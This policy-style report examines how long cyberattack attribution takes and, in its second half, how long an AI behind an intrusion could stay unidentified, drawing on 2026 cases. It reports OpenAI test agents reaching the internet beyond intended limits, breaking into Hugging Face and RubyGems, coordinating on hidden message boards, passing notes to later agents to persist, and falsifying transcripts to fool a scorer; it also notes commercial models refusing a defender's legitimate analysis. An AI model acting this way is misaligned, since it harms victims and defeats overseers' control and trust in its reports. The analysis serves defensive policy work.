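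None of the governments in the table publicly used force against Russia, North Korea or Iran over a cyberattack, however quickly they identified the culprit. Fear of escalation is probably the best explanation. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Iran was already striking back at its enemies in 2026, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Fridges to fighter bases* reports that it had threatened to use missiles that could reach Europe. Hamas was already firing its rockets, so using force against it probably carried less risk of escalation.

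In 2016, the same fear led the United States to delay its response to the DNC hack until after the election, when Russia could no longer disrupt the vote. It then responded more harshly than it had dared to earlier. Delay can therefore help a government that wants to retaliate, because the most dangerous moment may pass while it waits.

### Which came first

A government often decides how to respond and then chooses when to make the accusation. The response then helps to determine the delay, which statisticians call reverse causation. All of these comparisons assume instead that the attribution comes first and the response depends on it.

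Comparing what governments did after quick and slow attributions can badly mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government privately solves ten intrusions, each in 30 days. In five cases the minister wants to impose sanctions, so she names the culprit on day 40 and imposes them the same week. In the other five she wants to avoid a quarrel, so she waits until day 300 and issues a short condemnation. Her choice of response determines the delay, and she would do the same things if the investigators took 35 days instead of 30. An analyst who saw only that all the quick accusations led to sanctions and none of the slow ones did might wrongly conclude that delay restrains retaliation.

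The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because harsh responses often need more preparation, especially if allies have to agree on them. Suppose that in five more cases the minister wants joint sanctions with 20 other countries, and negotiating them takes until day 300. Half of the slow accusations would now come with tough sanctions. With enough cases like these, slow attribution would seem to cause harsh retaliation.

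The two biases can cancel out, so delay may have an effect even though the real cases show no pattern. Delay might restrain governments somewhat, but the slow preparation of joint responses could hide this.

The real cases show many signs of such planning. Albania announced the culprit and the punishment together, and so did the White House when it formally blamed Russia for SolarWinds. On 9 November, France had an accusation, a report with photographs of the suspects and a prosecutor's request for warrants all ready. It was hosting the G7 foreign ministers at the time and needed the EU's support a week later. When France accused the FSB in July, the EU issued its own statement the same day, as CERT-FR's *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set* (2026) records.

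Sanctions sometimes come before a public attribution. In April 2025, France blamed Russia's GRU for attacks that included the TV5Monde hack. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) notes that the EU had already sanctioned people who used the same hacking group. Those sanctions were mainly for the Bundestag hack. An analyst who looked only for responses after France's statement would miss them.

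Governments' policies on public attribution can also change. *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) describes how France long avoided naming foreign governments, even when the evidence clearly pointed to Moscow. In May 2025 President Macron announced that France would now attribute hostile acts systematically. If the refrigerator attack had happened three years earlier, France might have taken longer to name a culprit, or never named one. Any difference in delay between this attack and older French cases therefore partly reflects the change of policy.

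A better comparison would use delays that governments did not choose. If one victim had kept its logs and another had deleted them for ordinary technical reasons, the second attack would take longer to attribute regardless of what the victim's government wanted to do. With enough such pairs, a difference in how governments responded would be much better evidence of the effect of delay.

The second wave of refrigerator attacks may eventually provide something close to such a pair. If a European government blames Iran for it after six months or a year, the method and type of target will be the same as in the October attack, but the delay will be much longer. However, the damage in each country was smaller than in France, and the governments will still have chosen when to speak.

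## How long an AI behind an intrusion could stay unidentified

In 2026, AI systems broke into several organisations without their developers intending it. The delays in these cases give a rough idea of how long a rogue AI might go unidentified, but they probably understate it, because a known company was behind each intrusion and could check its own records.

### The 2026 incidents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. (An agent is an AI model set up to choose and carry out its own steps toward a goal.) OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but according to its technical report on the incident, they got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the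 intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's internal conclusion. OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so no government had to name anyone.

The table compares this case with four others from 2026. RubyGems is a site where programmers download shared code written in the Ruby language, and Gemini is Google's AI model.

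| Case | Start | What ends the count | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, OpenAI agents | 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI agent | 18 June | the Australian government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations, Anthropic models | April | Anthropic discloses the breaches, 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Three companies, a Gemini model | May | confirmation, September | 93 to 152 days |
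| RubyGems, OpenAI agents | 5 May | outside researchers name OpenAI, 11 September | 129 days |

The delays aren't strictly comparable because they're measured to different end points. The Australian figure is how long the victim went without being told, and OpenAI may have known for part of that time. The same goes for Anthropic's three breaches. Only the Hugging Face and RubyGems rows are much help in judging how long it took to work out who was responsible.

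The list also contains only incidents that somebody found. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* mentions a fourth incident, which Anthropic revealed in September. That same month, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had reported part of that day's activity, but only in August. Wiedermann-Moeller found no evidence that the probing had led to a break-in.

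### How investigators made the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, as an ordinary customer asking whether its data was safe. It did not yet suspect itself. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Investigators followed up and found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI.

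When they contacted Hugging Face, the company had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had only part of the evidence until they compared records.

This involved some luck. OpenAI reports that the activity behind the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents that triggered the alert had been less noticeable, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

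The RubyGems case shows how long identification can take when nobody compares an AI company's records with public reports of an attack. The site's security team announced a major attack on 12 May. By then, AI agents had uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, many of which made another site's servers fetch public documents from British local government websites. OpenAI presumably had records of these agents, and it could have read about the attack in May. An outside non-profit, the Nightingale Collective, named OpenAI on 11 September, 122 days after the announcement, and OpenAI then confirmed it.

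Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either it still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Two unnamed sources in The Standard's report support the first explanation. They say OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found it. The sources may be right, but this is also the explanation OpenAI would prefer.

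The Nightingale Collective had no access to OpenAI's logs. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, which is suggestive but would be very easy to fake. The collective found better evidence by comparing the packages with another case. A week earlier, it had described how a swarm of agents took over a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. The two swarms had accessed 49 of the same files and used the same methods to retrieve them.

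Investigators match attacks to human hacking groups in much the same way. Finding the first confirmed case to compare with took a long time, but getting from the wiki to RubyGems then took only a week. A rogue AI that keeps its habits might therefore be hardest to identify the first time it attacks.

### Whom the victims suspected

Neither Hugging Face nor RubyGems publicly suspected a state. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system from the start. The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, which seems unlike manual work by people. But the company didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. It considered both a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

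Within days, the victim knew roughly what had attacked it but not who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

These two victims were also unusually likely to suspect an AI. Hugging Face routinely works with AI agents, and the RubyGems attackers put great effort into collecting council documents that anyone could have downloaded. A power company's engineers might attribute similar logs to an efficient foreign intelligence service. A wrong suspicion would have come most easily in the Australian case, because files on a government health portal are the kind a spy or a fraudster might want.

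Motive is a poor guide to who is behind an intrusion when an AI is pursuing some narrow task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that tests AI models, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An investigator who began by asking who would benefit from the break-in would have suspected thieves, competitors and intelligence agencies long before considering this motive.

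The usual lists of suspects don't help either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) uses a standard set of six threat actors: states, criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, thrill seekers and insiders. None of the six is an AI acting on its own. If an AI did act on its own, an analyst who has to pick from this list will blame people for an intrusion that no person decided to carry out.

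### State hackers who use an AI

People may be directing an attack that an AI carries out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The AI did most of the work, and people made a few important decisions. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, about two months before it published the report.

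To its victims, that campaign might have looked much like the July attack, with many fast, automated actions. The developers had the evidence that distinguished the two. Anthropic could examine the accounts that had given Claude its instructions, while OpenAI could see that the agents came from its own test. Without such records, an official who knows that an AI carried out an attack still can't tell whether to punish a state, which may make sense in a case like the Claude campaign but would be a mistake in one like the July attack.

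Researchers also disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word for the July agents. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objects that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, stresses that the agents seem to have chosen Hugging Face and carried out the attack by themselves.

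Both describe the same events accurately. People told the agents to attack something, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and were outside its control until someone there knew what they were doing. OpenAI could then switch them off, which is an important difference from the rogue AI that people usually worry about.

### If no developer can help

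Investigators might not have records like OpenAI's if somebody ran a downloaded model on private machines without keeping logs, or if a developer hid its logs. The hardest case would be an AI that had copied itself onto computers nobody was monitoring.

None of the 2026 cases tests that situation, so they can't provide a typical delay, but they do give some idea of which clues an AI would leave. Hugging Face's own investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether Hugging Face had understood the name's importance before the two companies talked, but the police could have followed it up even if OpenAI had refused to cooperate. The RubyGems packages were publicly visible. Agents this careless might well be identified within months without help from their developer, and perhaps within weeks if investigators were lucky.

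An AI that was trying to hide could leave out its developer's name or insert someone else's. No one knows how long it, or a careful human spy, could then stay unidentified. For example, the intruders behind the five-year breach in Bulgaria had still not been officially named when their discovery was announced.

Identifying an AI could mean finding out which model it is, who started it, or which computers it is running on. The official needs to know which computers to get it switched off, and who started it to hold anyone responsible. The name of the model may help with neither, since thousands of people could have downloaded it. These answers could easily come months apart. A hosting company might tell the police which of its machines an attack came from long before anybody learns who started the AI.

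Even a helpful developer's records can be unreliable. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. An AI could do the same to fool investigators, so its transcripts need the same outside check as any log an intruder could have altered.

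Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR's remit didn't include OpenAI's own investigation, so METR doesn't confirm OpenAI's statement that it first suspected its agents on 20 July. Hugging Face has publicly agreed, however, that it learned of OpenAI's role only that week.

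Finding out why an AI attacked takes longer than finding out whose it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including into whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A government that wants to know whether another country's AI attacked by accident or on orders would have to wait for that kind of investigation.

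### Unnamed but not undisturbed

By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It did all this without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The argument that delay gives a rogue AI a long period of cover assumes that nobody can do much about an unidentified intruder, which was largely false in this case.

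Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for containing the attack. METR found that many of the agents had stopped by early on 12 July because their runs had ended, which would have made the attack easier to contain. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended then.

The RubyGems case offers some support for the cover argument. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 packages. But Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that after sign-ups reopened, the agents published another 88 packages, the last of them on 18 June. The site had disrupted the agents but not stopped them. Still, 88 packages in about a month is far fewer than the earlier total of more than 2,000 in two days. Some of the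 drop may reflect a change in the tasks OpenAI was giving the agents.

Inside its own network, by contrast, OpenAI knew whose agents they were and still let them carry on. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took that system offline and cut off the agents' access to it, but testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

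OpenAI's failure to see how serious this was helped the agents more than anonymity could have, since a correct attribution was available in those weeks and made no difference.

Identification mattered once OpenAI took the problem seriously, because Hugging Face could secure its own systems but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI blocked the test from running on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down the work involving that family of research models, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

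A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a rogue AI breaks into 10 new networks a week, and each victim gets rid of it after two weeks. On average, the number of networks it is inside at any time is

networks held = new break-ins per week × weeks until eviction = 10 × 2 = 20

If victims learn to evict the AI in one week, it holds only 10 networks at a time, whether or not anyone has identified it. But it still breaks into 120 networks over 12 weeks, roughly the delay in the Australian case. If somebody identifies it and switches it off after nine days, as happened in July, the total is about 13. Faster eviction limits how many networks the AI holds at once, but the total number of victims depends on how soon somebody identifies it and can switch it off.

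### What an AI could do with weeks or months

The agents in the July attack reached the internet on 8 July, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did this in five days, and 84 days is a very long time at that pace. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Shea-Blymyer called the attack the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation.

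However, the comparison exaggerates what an AI could do by itself. The agents were using OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, without the safeguards that its public products have. To keep going after its developer has noticed, an AI would need a copy of its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up the model), powerful machines to run it on, money or stolen accounts to pay for them, and a way to keep the machines' owners from noticing. ExploitGym tests none of this, and a model that is excellent at breaking into servers might still be very bad at paying for its own machines.

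The July agents were probably closer to the first half of that description. METR found that activity dropped when the agents' runs ended, which suggests that they depended heavily on OpenAI's testing schedule.

But the group outlasted its individual agents. OpenAI dismantled the agents' first message board in early July, and on 8 July other agents worked out a new way to build one. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Agents that stopped after a day or two left notes and tools for later ones, so a problem could last for months without any agent running that long or copying itself.

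The danger of a delay also depends on what the AI is trying to do. An agent collecting council documents might be a nuisance to a website's staff for three months. An agent given a task involving the control systems of several power companies could do serious damage in just one undisturbed week. The official can't tell from the length of the delay alone which of these she is facing.

The more an unidentified AI does, the harder it is for it to stay hidden. The July agents left more than 17,000 recorded events for Hugging Face to study, and a sudden flood of uploads led RubyGems to act within a day or so. A more cautious AI could work slowly enough to look like normal traffic, but it would get less done each week. For most of a long delay, it would have to ration risky moves, as a human spy does.

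Defenders can use AI too. A language model helped Hugging Face's monitoring spot the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they refused to process the attack data. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A victim without such a model ready would have been slower, and most power companies probably don't have one ready.

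In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, an investigator who worked on METR's report calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. That may be too gloomy, since researchers found several more incidents within weeks. But the agents in all of these cases were clumsy in ways that helped the people looking for them, and it would be unwise to count on later agents being as clumsy.

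### What would shorten the delay

The quickest improvement would be for developers to search their own records whenever somebody reports an unexplained attack. RubyGems announced its attack on 12 May. If OpenAI had checked that week whether any of its agents had uploaded packages there, it might have found the answer about four months earlier. It might also have caught the 13 May probing of Hugging Face. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks this could have prevented the July attack.

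Victims can help by publishing technical details early. The official could send the big AI developers a list of the addresses, accounts and stolen credentials involved in the power company intrusion, and ask each of them to look for a match. She could do the same with the companies that host the servers the attack came from. She wouldn't need to suspect AI in particular to do this, and it would take very little effort.

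She should be careful about what she concludes if they all say no. Suppose she starts by giving a 10% probability to a rogue AI. She thinks that half of such AIs would be running at a developer that she can ask, and that a developer's search would find the evidence 80% of the time. If the culprit is a rogue AI, the chance that every search comes back empty is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If it isn't, she assumes they will all come back empty. The probability of a rogue AI falls to

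0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0625

or about 6%. That is lower than before, but far from zero, since the searches can't rule out an AI running somewhere else. The 80% may also be generous, as the RubyGems attack apparently went unrecognised at OpenAI for months. One match, by contrast, could settle the case within a day, as it did on 20 July.

Quick notification also matters. A developer that discovers its AI inside somebody else's system already knows the source of the intrusion, so any further delay is its choice. Telling the victim immediately, even before the details are clear, lets the victim look for damage and stop suspecting others. The developer can publish the full story later. OpenAI told Hugging Face within hours of making the connection in July but, according to the Nightingale Collective's sources, never told RubyGems.

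Outside investigators help when a developer has missed something or would rather not look. They found the RubyGems attack, the German wiki and the May probing from evidence outside OpenAI. Outside investigation works much better for attacks on public websites than for attacks on private networks. No volunteer could have looked through the power company's logs, so the official would have to rely on a government agency or a hired security company.

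### How delay can protect two parties at once

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the July attack would have been an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. That seems right, though much would depend on the company's response. If it had admitted the mistake within ten days and let in outside investigators, as OpenAI did, the crisis might have been short. If it had said nothing, American officials would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack by the Chinese state, with very similar evidence for both.

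The country where a model was developed is weak evidence of who used it, especially if anyone can download it. International law also doesn't treat everything a private company does as an act of its government. But a minister under pressure may not make those distinctions in the first week after an attack.

Suppose that the intruder at the power company in the official's case is a rogue AI, and that her investigators suspect her country's rival because the AI uses some of the rival's tools. The minister agrees to wait four months for better evidence, which protects the rival from sanctions it doesn't deserve. But the delay also protects the AI if the investigators spend those months studying the rival's hackers, because nobody asks the AI developers to search their records. Meanwhile, the AI may be breaking into other power companies.

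If she had accused somebody sooner, she would have blamed the rival and helped the AI even more, because investigators usually stop looking once they think they have solved a case. The cover argument is therefore a reason to investigate faster and more widely, not to retaliate faster.

While sanctions are on hold, she can still warn other power companies and ask hosting companies to shut down the servers the intruder used. She loses nothing by taking these steps early, even if the rival turns out to be the culprit.

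An AI identified as the culprit may have nothing to strike, as Lynn said of terrorist groups, and there is no obvious reason to think sanctions would deter it. The people who built or ran it can face legal consequences, and Schneier asks why OpenAI hadn't been charged under American computer crime law. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record noted it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

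A government caught inside another country's power grid could also claim that one of its AI systems had escaped from a test. The July attack has made that claim more believable than it was in 2025. The accused government could support it by releasing the system's records and letting independent investigators examine them, as METR did at OpenAI. Refusing would leave the official with little reason to believe the claim, though it wouldn't prove that the attack was deliberate, since governments have other reasons to keep outsiders away from their cyber weapons.
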